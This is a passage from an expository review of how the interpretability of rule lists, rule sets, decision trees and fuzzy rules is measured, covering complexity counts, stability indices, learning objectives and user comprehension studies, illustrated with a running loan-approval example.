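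Papers count the size of a rule set differently. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) defines the complexity of a rule set as its total number of conditions, which is 6 for the loan rules. The "total size" in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* also counts the class that each rule assigns, so the loan rules have a total size of 9.

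The average pairwise overlap is only 5%, but 15 of the 100 applicants match two rules and another 20 match none, leaving 65 who match exactly one. Lakkaraju and colleagues, who proposed overlap as a measure of interpretability, use a tie-breaking function for cases that match several rules and a default class for cases that match none. In their experiments, 14% to 22% of cases needed one or the other. For the loan rules, the figure would be 35%. This overstates the problem, because R1 and R2 both approve the ten applicants they share. Only the five who match R2 and R3 get conflicting decisions, so conflicting overlaps are worth counting separately.

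Whether two rules overlap also depends on the definition used. Lakkaraju and colleagues count overlap in the data, while *A Scalable Two Stage Approach* treats two rules as overlapping if any possible case satisfies both. R1 and R3 do not overlap under either definition. If R1 required only high income, and no high earner in the records had missed payments, the overlap in the data would still be zero, but a new high earner with two missed payments would match both rules.

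Trees need different counts. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) uses the depth (the length of the longest path), the number of nodes and the number of leaves (end points), which equals the number of rules. The loan tree has a depth of 4, nine nodes and five leaves. Every applicant follows exactly one path, so the uncovered share and the overlap are both zero.

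The loan tree has only four questions, but writing its five paths as separate rules takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14 conditions. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* that the tree structure makes such rules longer than necessary. For instance, the rule that rejects people for high debt also requires them to have long employment and savings, which are irrelevant to the rejection.

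Guidotti and colleagues also distinguish the complexity of a whole model from that of a single prediction. A prediction from the loan tree can take four questions, but 80 of the 100 applicants need only one.

### Lists and sets of the same size

The loan list and its order-free version each have three rules, six conditions and a mean rule length of 2, but they are not equally easy to read. The order-free version rejects people with two or more missed payments if they also have short employment, no savings or debt that is not low.

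Suppose an applicant has high income, two missed payments, long employment, savings and high debt. To establish that R3 decides this case in the list, a reader has to check all six conditions: two to rule out R1, three to rule out R2 and one for R3 itself. If R3 were in a set, the reader would only have to check the number of missed payments. Lakkaraju and colleagues give a medical example, a list whose third rule predicts diabetes for patients with a certain body mass index who are 60 or older. The rule has two printed conditions, but it applies only to patients who match neither of the two rules above it, which adds four more conditions.

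The set loses this advantage when rules conflict. The order-free loan rules cannot conflict, because they all predict rejection. But Yang and van Leeuwen note that when rules cover only one class, the explanation for the other class is that none of the rules applied, which is hard to follow if there are many rules.

*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a score for comparing lists, sets and trees. It is called CREP, for "Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability", and it weights each rule's conditions by the share of cases that use the rule:

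CREP = sum over all rules of (conditions × coverage).

In a list, conditions accumulate from the top, so R1 has two, R2 has five, and R3 and the default have six each. In a set, each rule has only its own conditions, but the default has all the rules' conditions, because a reader has to check that every rule fails. The table applies the score to the loan example. For the list, it uses the applicants decided at each step as the coverage.

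| Form | Rules | Conditions | CREP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan list | 3 | 6 | 4.15 |
| The same three rules as a set | 3 | 6 | 3.25 |
| Order-free rejection rules | 3 | 6 | 5.4 to 6.0 |
| Loan tree | 5 | 14 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

(The ranges arise because we don't know how many of the 15 rejected applicants have short employment, no savings or high debt.)

CREP separates forms that look identical on the usual counts, and it shows why a tree with 14 conditions can be quick to use. But its poor score for the order-free rules is misleading, because the formula counts repeated conditions as if the reader had to check each one afresh. Those rules leave 85 applicants to the default, and CREP counts six conditions for each applicant. All three rules begin with the same test of missed payments, so for 80 of the 85, checking that feature once rules out all three.

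The paper compared five methods on ten data sets. RuleCOSI+, which condenses a collection of trees into a rule list, had the fewest rules on many of the data sets but a higher CREP than the other methods. Re-RX with J48graft had slightly more rules than most methods but a much lower CREP. The paper concludes that trees are the better choice when interpretability matters. It did not test readers, so its evidence that CREP measures interpretability is that the scores agree with its own reading of two sets of example rules.

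Another way to compare forms is to count the features in the shortest sufficient reason for each decision, building on the work of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev. For the 80 applicants with fewer than two missed payments, that one fact is enough. The 15 rejections need two facts, and the five remaining approvals need three (long employment, savings and low debt). The average is 1.25 for the list, the order-free rules and the tree, because they make the same decision for every possible applicant. The count therefore describes the decisions and does not measure how hard it is to find the reasons in a particular text.

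### Stability and the Dice index

A short rule set is of limited use if a slightly different sample would have produced different rules. In *SIRUS*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) argue that an interpretable model must be stable as well as simple and predictive. Their example is factory engineers who rerun an analysis when a new batch of data arrives. If the rules change each time, the engineers have good reason to distrust them. Decision trees are especially unstable, since removing just 2–3% of the training data can give a tree quite a different structure.

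Bénard and colleagues call a learning method stable if two independent samples lead to similar lists of rules. They measure the similarity of rule sets A and B with the Dice index, which runs from 0 (no rules in common) to 1 (identical sets):

Dice = 2 × (rules in both A and B) / (rules in A + rules in B).

Suppose the lender learns the three loan rules from one sample and four rules from another, and R1 and R3 appear in both. The index is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 4/7, or 0.57. The Jaccard index, a common alternative, divides the number of shared rules by the number of distinct rules across both sets, which gives 2/5, or 0.40. Stability figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same index.

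Numerical thresholds make it hard to match rules. If one sample produces "savings above $2,000" and the other "savings above $2,050", most readers would consider them the same rule, but they don't count as a match in the index. Tree-based methods usually place a threshold midway between two observed values. With continuous features, two independent samples almost never give the same midpoint, and Bénard and colleagues show that the index is therefore zero with probability 1 for any such method.

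SIRUS, which was among the methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues compared, avoids this problem by restricting the thresholds:

1. It finds the nine values that divide each numerical feature into ten equally large groups, and allows trees to split only at those values.
2. It grows a random forest, typically with about ten times as many trees as usual, and treats the path to every node as a candidate rule.
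3. It keeps the rules that occur in more than a chosen share of the trees.
4. It removes rules whose output follows from more frequent ones.
5. It predicts by averaging the outputs of the remaining rules.

SIRUS identifies a threshold by its position among the nine, so two rules match if both split savings at, say, the third position, even if that is $2,000 in one sample and $2,050 in the other. Step 3 matters at least as much, because a rule that recurs across thousands of randomised trees is likely to recur in a new sample. Bénard and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of getting the same rules from two samples approaches 1 as the samples grow.

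SIRUS had the best average rank for stability across 19 public data sets. The rival methods used the same ten-group version of the data when stability was measured. On one of the data sets, which contains 1,000 German credit applications, a random forest had an error (1 − AUC) of 0.20.

| Method | Rules | Stability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER (adds one rule at a time) | 3 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
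| BRL (Bayesian rule list) | 4 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| CART (decision tree) | 18 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| SIRUS | 20 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| RuleFit | 33 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Node Harvest | 33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| CBA (association rules) | 69 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The smallest rule set was the least stable, and the most accurate one was almost as unstable, so neither size nor accuracy can be used as a measure of stability. SIRUS was more stable than RuleFit but slightly less accurate. RuleFit had the best average rank for accuracy across the 19 data sets.

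These stability figures are probably too high for every method. Bénard and colleagues had no independent samples, so they compared the models from tenfold cross-validation. Any two of those models share eight-ninths of their training data, so the figures only measure stability under a small change in the data. Comparing models trained on two separate samples of applicants would be a harder test.

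The index also compares only the text of the rules. The loan list and the order-free rejection rules have no rule in common, so their Dice index is 0, even though they make the same decision for every possible applicant. Bénard and colleagues define the index as 1 when both sets are empty, so a method that never finds any rules gets a perfect stability score.

The stability of SIRUS comes with overlap between its rules. Each rule gives one output if its conditions hold and another if they don't, so every rule applies to every case. For passengers on the *Titanic*, SIRUS produced seven rules, five or six of which typically recurred between cross-validation models. One rule states that women in first or second class had a 95% chance of survival. But for a woman in first class who paid £50 and had no parents or children aboard, the seven outputs are 74%, 56%, 95%, 50%, 35%, 64% and 72%, and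 the model's prediction is their average, 64%. Averaging does little harm to AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks passengers, but it means that a reader can't get the prediction from a single rule, even the most relevant one.

### What the learning methods optimise

Some methods build measures of simplicity into the search for rules. The interpretable decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues start from a large pool of candidate rules and select the subset with the best overall score. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) describes the objective as a linear combination of criteria such as the number of rules, their maximum length, their overlap and their errors. In simplified form, the method looks for a low value of

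w₁ × rules + w₂ × length + w₃ × overlap + w₄ × errors,

where the user chooses the weights w. Lakkaraju and colleagues also reward rule sets that cover the whole feature space and describe rare classes. Finding the best subset is computationally intractable in general, but their algorithm guarantees a score of at least two-fifths of the optimum. Their sets had up to 62% fewer rules than the decision lists they compared them with, and the rules were up to 63% shorter.

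The weights determine which kind of simplicity counts most. Removing R1 from the loan list changes no decisions and leaves two rules with four conditions. The number of applicants who match two rules falls from 15 to 5. But the uncovered share rises from 20% to 50%, so the reader learns less about why most people get loans. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the user cares about coverage, which no formula can determine.

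Which of two rule sets is smaller can depend on whether rules or conditions are counted. A set of two rules with four conditions each has fewer rules than a set of three rules with two conditions each, but it has more conditions in total, eight rather than six. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* reports that an earlier method, which minimised the number of rules first and the number of conditions second, produced larger sets than its own method, which minimises total size directly.

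Interpretable decision sets need a lot of tuning and computing time. Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, count seven weights to tune, none with an upper limit. Filip and Kliegr, in *PyIDS*, describe the method as computationally intensive and offer an implementation up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original.

Zhang and Gionis simplify the objective to two parts. They set a limit on the number of rules and look for the set that maximises

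quality + λ × diversity,

where λ controls the trade-off. A rule has high quality if it covers many cases of its class and the mix of classes among the cases it covers differs sharply from the mix in the whole data set. Diversity is the sum of the Jaccard distances between all pairs of rules:

distance(r, s) = 1 − (cases matching both) / (cases matching at least one).

The distance is 1 − 10/65 = 0.85 for R1 and R2, 1 − 5/50 = 0.90 for R2 and R3, and 1 for R1 and R3. Zhang and Gionis compared their method with others on five data sets. The table shows the results for "cardio", which has 2,126 records in three classes. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that a method classifies correctly, averaged over the three classes, so guessing would score 33%.

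| Method | Rules | Mean length | Records matching two or more rules | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable decision sets | 3 | 1.0 | 1,377 | 33% |
| CN2 (adds one rule at a time) | 48 | 3.9 | 1,695 | 41% |
| CBA (association rules) | 100 | 4.8 | 1,424 | 56% |
| Diverse Rule Sets | 48 | 9.3 | 81 | 71% |

Diverse Rule Sets almost eliminated overlap and was the most accurate, but it used over nine conditions per rule, or about 450 in total. Zhang and Gionis acknowledge this drawback. Much as in a tree, a rule needs extra conditions to exclude cases that belong to other rules. With λ set to zero, the method used 22 rules with a mean length of 7.9 on this data set, compared with 53 rules and a mean length of 9.0 at the highest setting.

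The result for interpretable decision sets deserves less weight because Zhang and Gionis had difficulty tuning the method, could give it only a few hundred candidate rules, and report no results for it on the two largest data sets. Lakkaraju and colleagues found the method nearly as accurate as random forests on their own data. The difference between the two reports suggests that users who cannot tune the weights well may get short rules that predict nothing.

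Yang and van Leeuwen object that the rules in both methods still have a hidden order. When rules conflict, interpretable decision sets use the rule with the highest F1 score, and Diverse Rule Sets uses the most accurate rule. They illustrate this with a flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 on 20 December, in snow. One rule gives winter flights in snow a 72% probability of delay, and another gives evening flights from large hubs 35%. If the snow rule ranks higher, the hub rule applies only to evening flights that don't leave in winter snow, as it would in a rule list, but the printed rules don't show this exception.

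Their method, TURS (for "truly unordered rule sets"), attaches no exception to either rule. For a flight that matches both, it predicts the delay rate among all flights that match at least one. Suppose 100 past flights matched the snow rule, of which 72 were late, and 900 matched the hub rule, of which 315 were late. If 20 flights matched both, and 16 of those were late, then 980 flights matched at least one rule and 371 of them were late. TURS would predict a 38% probability of delay, although 80% of the past flights that matched both rules were late.

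Such errors are part of the design. Yang and van Leeuwen prove that overlapping rules with different predictions cause an unavoidable loss in fit, which disappears as the predictions converge. The search therefore favours rules that agree wherever they overlap, and either rule is then a fair explanation of the prediction. To choose between rule sets, TURS applies the minimum description length principle and minimises

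bits needed to describe the rules + bits needed to describe the data given the rules.

A longer rule takes more bits to encode and must predict well enough to offset them, so the user has no weights to set. Yang and van Leeuwen report simpler models than those of rival methods, with competitive predictive performance. TURS cannot guarantee finding the best set because exact optimisation is infeasible and it relies on a heuristic search, whereas the other two objectives come with a bound on how far the result can fall short.

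### Better scores without clearer rules

A rule set can improve on most of these measures without becoming easier to understand. Suppose the lender defines a new feature, "financially secure", which is true for anyone with long employment, savings and low debt. R2 now has one condition instead of three, which reduces total conditions from six to four, mean length from 2 to 1.33, and the number of features from five to three. But every decision is the same, and a reader still has to look up the three original conditions to know what "financially secure" means.

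Weighted sums have the same effect. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a condition that tests whether 0.3 × age + 0.7 × blood pressure exceeds a threshold. It counts as one condition, but few people could apply it in their heads, so Guidotti and colleagues include the complexity of each condition in the complexity of a rule. A simple way to do this is to count the original features behind every condition, which would bring the loan rules' total back to six.

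Averages can improve when a rule set grows. Suppose the lender adds the rule "IF the applicant works for the lender, THEN approve", which matches one applicant who previously matched nothing. Mean rule length falls from 2 to 1.75, and the uncovered share falls from 20% to 19%. There are now six pairs of rules instead of three, so average pairwise overlap halves to 0.025, although 15 applicants still match two rules. Zhang and Gionis warn that their diversity score has this weakness when there are many small rules. On a data set of 16,348 records, CN2's rules had an average diversity of 0.98 out of 1, but about 13,000 records matched more than one rule. Zhang and Gionis consider the number of such records a better measure.

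Counts also don't measure how clear each condition is. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* objects to thresholds such as a credit amount of 10,841.5, because a reader cannot tell why the method chose that number, and argues that named categories are easier to grasp. This is plausible, but only tests with readers can establish how much such differences matter.

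A packed feature is sometimes an improvement. Body mass index combines height and weight, and doctors find it easier to use than the two separately. Guidotti and colleagues require that users of an interpretable model already know what every feature means. "Financially secure" might meet that requirement for loan officers who use the term every day, but a rejected applicant would still need to hear about employment, savings and debt.

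## Tests of how well people can use rules

Comprehensibility is how well people can use a model's rules to answer questions about it. Researchers measure it by showing people some rules and a case, asking a question with a known answer, and recording what people answer and how long they take.

### Building a comprehension test

Suppose the lender tests its staff on the original loan list. The applicant in the test has a high income, two missed payments, long employment, savings and low debt. The table shows one question of each common type.

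| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Will the lender approve or reject this applicant? | Approve, because R2 is the first rule that matches |
| Verification | The system rejected this applicant. Do the rules support that decision? | No |
| Counterfactual | The system approved this applicant. Would the decision change if the applicant had no savings? | Yes, because R2 would no longer match and R3 would |

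The model here has only two possible decisions, so a random guess is right half the time on any of these questions. If a model has many possible outputs, simulation questions become much harder to guess, while the other two types still have yes-or-no answers. A score of 70% would then be more impressive on simulation questions than on the other two types.

Researchers usually record accuracy, response time and rated difficulty. Response time can reveal differences between rule sets that everyone uses correctly, but it is hard to interpret without accuracy, because people who guess also answer quickly. It can also combine the time spent learning a model with the time spent applying it. *Editable Machine Learning Models?* reports that Muggleton and colleagues (2018) separated the two by recording how long participants studied a model before they used it. Rated difficulty measures perceived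 understanding, and a reader can find a rule easy while misreading it.

Prior knowledge can spoil a test. A reader who assumes that lenders turn down people with missed payments may wrongly answer "reject" to the simulation question without noticing R2. If the applicant had no savings, the same assumption would give the right answer without reading the rules. Researchers therefore look for topics that are equally unfamiliar or equally familiar to all participants. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people to choose food and medicine for aliens. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, used trees that classify animals, which require only elementary biology.

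### New concepts, length and repetition

Lage and colleagues wrote their rule sets by hand to resemble those that learning methods produce. In one example, an alien who is calm, or who is nodding in sunny weather, wants either spices or a combination of vegetables and grains. Every question described a different alien, so participants could not carry preferences over from one question to the next. A dictionary on the screen listed which foods counted as grains, spices and so on.

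The medicine questions had the same logical structure as the food questions, with symptoms in place of settings and drugs in place of foods. Each invented drug name began with the same letter as its class (Aerove was an antibiotic), so that the names would be about as easy to use as familiar food names. The team intended the food questions to feel low-risk and the medicine questions high-risk.

They varied three properties of the rule sets, each in both domains, which made six experiments:

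- **Size.** The sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's output had 2 or 5 terms.
- **New concepts.** The sets contained 1, 3 or 5 concepts built from several conditions, which Lage and colleagues call "cognitive chunks". Some sets defined each concept on a line of its own and then used its name. Others wrote the conditions out wherever they applied.
- **Repetition.** The input conditions appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in a set of six lines.

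Each person took part in one experiment and answered 12 or 18 questions, divided equally among simulation, verification and counterfactual questions. The team recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, but analysed data from only 367. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, and six people who took more than five minutes on a single question.

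The table shows how many seconds each change added to the response time, counting only correct answers.

| Change to the rule set | Range tested | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output | 2 to 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | – | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 2 to 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

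Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. Going from 2 lines to 10 added eight or nine seconds, and going from the least repetition to the most added three to six. The effects of new concepts, and of naming them, were statistically significant in both domains after a correction for the number of tests. The effects of size were significant in only one domain, which is food according to the paper's text but medicine according to its table of results. Repetition had no significant effect in either domain, but each experiment had only 52 to 70 participants, which may be too few to detect a difference of a few seconds.

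Lage and colleagues had expected naming intermediate concepts to help. Instead, people were faster when they read one long line than when they had to find a definition on one line and apply it on another. The lender's "financially secure" feature made R2 shorter, but these results suggest that it would slow down someone reading the rule for the first time. It might not slow down a loan officer who uses the term every day. Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiarity changes the effect, and they cite Schmid and colleagues (2016), who found that intermediate concepts people recognised sometimes made simulation faster.

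None of the changes to the rule sets had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions made accuracy the main goal and speed the second. Participants could therefore spend more time on harder rules instead of getting them wrong. In pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when people were asked to answer quickly or within a time limit. A loan officer with a queue of applications might therefore make mistakes on rules that only slowed these participants down.

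The type of question affected accuracy. In the size experiments, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of those for a simulation question in the medicine experiment, and under a fifth in the food experiment. Someone who got 90% of simulation questions right would therefore get about 69% of counterfactual questions right in the medicine experiment and 62% in the food experiment. The gap was smaller in the other experiments. Counterfactual questions also took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer. Lage and colleagues suggest that for both types, people first worked out the model's output and then did the extra step. A team that tests only simulation may therefore overestimate how well people understand its rules.

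Participants also rated each explanation from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard). The ratings largely followed the response times, with each new concept adding about 0.2 points and each new line 0.05. The two measures may agree partly because Mechanical Turk workers earn a higher rate of pay when they finish a task sooner.

New concepts clearly mattered more than repetition, but the comparison between concepts and lines is uneven. Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that participants had to use every concept to reach the answer, to stop them from skimming. Extra lines in the size experiments were often irrelevant to the alien in question, so participants could skip them. Some of the difference between six seconds and one therefore arises because participants had to work through the concepts but could skip many of the extra lines.

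### Tree size and the depth of the question

Piltaver and colleagues measured that difference directly. They gave 98 questions to 69 people, 52 of whom answered them all. Their 11 main decision trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals or amphibians, using facts such as whether the animal has a backbone. Four of the six tasks had right answers.

| Task | What the reader does | Correct | Mean time |
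|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Finds an animal's class from a table of facts about it | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Says which facts must change, which must stay the same and which are irrelevant if the animal is to end up in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checks a general statement against the tree, such as that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Finds the property that sets a few members of a class apart, such as birds that cannot fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

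Classifying is a simulation task and explaining is a kind of counterfactual task, so counterfactual questions were harder in both studies, although the explain task's times also include more mouse clicks. The validate task's familiar topic is a weakness, because anyone who knows that frogs breathe could reject the statement about amphibians without looking at the tree.

Piltaver and colleagues introduced a measure called question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer a question. In the loan tree, a question about someone with no missed payments has a depth of 1, while one about someone with two missed payments, long employment, savings and high debt has a depth of 4. Both questions use the same tree, so its depth and number of leaves cannot explain any difference in how long the questions take to answer.

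To isolate the effect of question depth (how far down the tree the answer is), the team compared questions about trees with the same, or nearly the same, number of leaves and the same branching factor (the number of branches at each split). In the classify task, deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated them significantly harder in 16 of 18. More leaves or a higher branching factor also slowed people down, except when the answer was near the top of the tree. Question depth mattered more than the number of leaves, but the difference was smaller in the validate and discover tasks, where people had to look through more of the tree.

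Negation had a larger effect than any of these properties. People were slower and less accurate when the statement they were checking contained a negative. None of the usual counts would reflect this, since "does not have savings" counts as one condition, just as "has savings" does.

In a separate task, the respondents rated how comprehensible each whole tree was. The table shows how closely simple measures of a tree correlated with its average rating, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

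| Measure | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depth of the tree | 0.57 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 |

The figure of 0.97 is easy to overinterpret, because it comes from only 11 trees and describes perceived understanding. When the same people had to answer questions, the number of leaves was a weaker guide than the depth of the question. The two results are compatible, because someone rating a whole tree has no particular question in mind and can only judge how much there is to read.

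Piltaver and colleagues also proposed two formulas that take account of where the leaves are. One adds up the depths of all the leaves, which gives 14 for the loan tree, and had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings. The other adds up the branching factors along the path to each leaf and had a correlation of 0.90, which rose to 0.94 when they weighted each leaf by the share of cases that reach it. If every split in a tree has two branches, this weighted score is exactly twice the tree's CREP score. CREP was not tested on readers in its own paper, but this result gives it some support as a predictor of how hard people think a tree is. The ratings don't measure how well people would use the tree.

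Marques-Silva and Ignatiev would set a harder test than any of these tasks by asking people for minimal reasons why a model made one decision or did not make another. The explain task comes closest, but the number of clicks it required equalled the depth of the question, so people seem to have earned credit for reporting every condition on the path, including any not needed for a minimal explanation. The 87.7% success rate is therefore good evidence that people can follow a path through a small tree, but little evidence that they can identify which conditions on it are unnecessary.

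### Rule sets and rule lists

The best-known comparison of rule sets with rule lists is a 2016 user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues. They tested 47 data science students, according to *Editable Machine Learning Models?*. The multiple-choice questions mostly asked students to apply a model to a case, though a few cases left out information that the model needed. Other questions asked students to describe in their own words which cases a model puts in a given class, and judges marked the descriptions. According to Lage and colleagues, students wrote these descriptions faster and more accurately with rule sets than with rule lists.

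Describing a class is a demanding task when the rules form a list. To describe everyone the loan list rejects, a reader has to combine separate rules into "two or more missed payments, but not the combination of long employment, savings and low debt". With the order-free version, the reader can copy out three rules. The list also requires the reader to handle a negative, which Piltaver and colleagues found particularly difficult for readers. Lists might do better on simulation questions about cases that match the first rule, since the reader can stop there.

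The study compared models from different learning methods, which can differ in more than whether their rules are ordered. In the same paper's experiments on data, the decision sets had fewer and shorter rules than the decision lists. If the models in the user study also differed in size, some of the students' advantage may have come from having less to read. An experiment that wrote one model in both forms, as in the loan example, would separate the effect of rule order from that of size.

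Lakkaraju and colleagues also want little overlap between rules, but Lage and colleagues suggest that their findings count against prioritising this. They equate minimising overlap with minimising repeated conditions, and repetition had little effect on response time. But overlap and repetition are different. "IF two or more missed payments, THEN reject" and "IF no missed payments AND high income, THEN approve" both mention missed payments, yet no applicant can match both. R1 and R2 have no feature in common, and ten applicants match both. The experiments on repetition therefore leave open how much trouble overlapping rules cause, especially when the rules give conflicting answers.

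### Fuzzy rules

Conditions in a fuzzy rule can be partly true, whereas those in the rules so far are either true or false. The lender might count savings as "high" to degree 0 at $1,000 and degree 1 at $5,000, rising steadily in between, so savings of $4,000 are high to degree 0.75. Suppose the rule is "IF savings are high AND debt is low, THEN approve", and the applicant's debt is low to degree 0.6. A common method takes the smaller of the two numbers, so the rule supports approval to degree 0.6. If a competing rule supports rejection to degree 0.3, the lender approves.

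Fuzzy rules can be compact. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) gives an example in which ordinary rules needed six lines to reproduce the decisions of three fuzzy rules. Fuzzy rules also use everyday words such as "high" and "low", so their advocates often present them as interpretable. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) calls this interpretability a myth when the rules come from data. Even if each rule is readable, an accurate model typically needs many of them, and they may have weights and interact in complicated ways. The learning method also adjusts what "high" means to improve predictions, so the word may no longer mean what a reader expects.

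The same critique raises the question of how to display the rules. If readers see only words, they cannot answer a simulation question about an applicant with $3,000, because they don't know how high that is. If they also see the numerical definitions, they can work out the answer, but the rules lose much of their simplicity.

Researchers have proposed many formulas for scoring fuzzy rules. According to the overview *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, the factors these formulas have to capture include the number of rules, features and linguistic terms (words such as "high"), and the shapes of the numerical definitions. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025) built a tool called FuzzIC that computes several criteria from the literature, then tested the criteria in a user study. Some criteria captured characteristics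 that significantly improved interpretability, while others had less influence than the researchers had expected. Adding all the criteria together with equal weights would therefore give the less influential ones too much weight.

Choosing the right weights may not solve the problem, because users disagree. Respondents to a web poll described in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* gave widely differing answers, although comparing the answers revealed some distinct types of user. The paper concludes that a single numerical index is not enough, and that a good index should adapt to the problem and to the user's criteria.

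### Larger rule sets and other readers

Lage and colleagues found similar results in both domains. Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one domain, 19 were clearly in the same direction in both, and the other two were inconclusive in one domain. But the questions had the same logic in both domains, so this mainly shows that changing the words made little difference. The closest thing to a replication is an earlier version of the experiments by Narayanan and colleagues (2018), which used only verification questions and sets of 2, 6 or 10 lines. They also found that new concepts and extra lines mattered much more than repetition, and that people did better with one complex line than with several simple ones. All six of them also worked on the 2019 paper, and the aliens and the layout of the experiments were largely the same, so a flaw in the design would probably have affected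 both studies.

The ranking from the alien experiments may not hold for other data sets. In 2018, Lage, Ross and colleagues, in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's performance, instead of a formula for simplicity, to guide the search for a model. The results tended to favour different formulas on different data sets, though the paper describes this only as a trend.

The rule sets in these experiments were also small. The longest had 10 lines, plus definitions in some cases, and the largest tree had 11 leaves. Learning methods often produce far more rules, such as the 48 that CN2 learned from the "cardio" data. At one second per line, 38 extra rules would add 38 seconds, but nobody has shown that the relationship stays linear. People might give up on a long list, or learn to search it efficiently. Piltaver and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to large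 trees.

Lage and colleagues analysed 367 people after excluding 59% of those recruited, mainly people who could not, or did not try to, answer the practice questions. The exclusions made the comparisons between rule sets cleaner, but the accuracy figures therefore describe people who could already do the task. About 93% of the 367 lived in the United States or Canada, and over 60% had a degree.

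Piltaver and colleagues tested 19 people with doctorates in data mining and 26 students who completed every task. Experts and students did equally well at validating statements, but the experts got 96% right in the explain task and 89% in the discover task, compared with 83% and 64% for the students. If only students had been tested, the trees would have looked much less useful for finding unusual cases. Loan officers fit neither group, since they know a lot about lending and probably little about classification trees.

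The order of the effects is more likely to hold in other settings than their size. In both main studies, people slowed down most when they had to work through more of the rules to reach an answer, and less when the additional text was irrelevant to the question. A lender could reasonably make the most common applications the easiest to trace and avoid new terms that staff would have to look up, but it could not promise that each term it removed would save six seconds. Predictions of errors from the structure of the rules have even less basis, because neither study found a statistically significant effect of size or question depth on accuracy.

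### Editing the rules

A person can answer simulation questions by applying rules mechanically, without understanding how the rules work together. *Editable Machine Learning Models?* argues that researchers would learn more by having people change a model in a realistic interface than by giving them a questionnaire. Being able to change a model also matters in practice, because European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, and whoever intervenes may need to correct the model.

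The paper describes an editor in which participants can add or remove conditions, write new rules, delete rules and change their order. They can test the edited rules on a set of cases and see how many the rules get right. The software records and timestamps each test and each rule saved, added or deleted, so researchers can see both a participant's final rules and the steps that led to them.

For the loan list, a task might be to reject everyone with two or more missed payments without changing any other decision. A reader who thinks each rule applies independently would leave the list unchanged, because R3 already appears to reject these applicants. A reader who understands that the rules apply in order would see that R2 approves five of them before R3 is applied, and would move R3 above R2.

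But deleting R2 has the same effect. The five applicants then fall through to R3, and the other 20 whose outcome R2 had determined reach the default, which approves them. A participant who deleted one of the three rules at random would therefore succeed a third of the time. Researchers would need to choose tasks that participants cannot solve by deleting a rule at random, or use the recorded steps to check whether participants understood the rules.

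The developers had a similar problem in their own trials, whose logs date from early 2020. Participants recruited online tended to only delete rules, the easiest operation, until the instructions required several edits of each kind. Participants also seemed to have trouble connecting changes in the accuracy score with their edits, partly because the editor did not make it easy to undo the last step. An earlier trial with undergraduates produced too few valid submissions for meaningful statistical analysis.

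These trials do not establish that editing is a better test than questions. People might score poorly because the interface is awkward or they lack knowledge of the subject, or score well by trying edits until the accuracy improves. The paper also cites a more encouraging study by Yang and colleagues (2019), in which language-processing engineers considerably improved the classification of texts by refining rules that a program had extracted from data. This shows that experts can make useful edits. To find out whether editing detects misunderstandings that questions miss, researchers would have to give the same people both kinds of test on the same rules.

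## Plausible rules and preferred rules

A loan officer can apply a rule without a single mistake and still refuse to use it. Comprehension tests don't detect this, because they score people's answers and not whether they believe the rule. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, separate three properties that the word "interpretable" tends to blur, and define each by comparing two models:

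- One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.
- It is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge.
- It is more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it.

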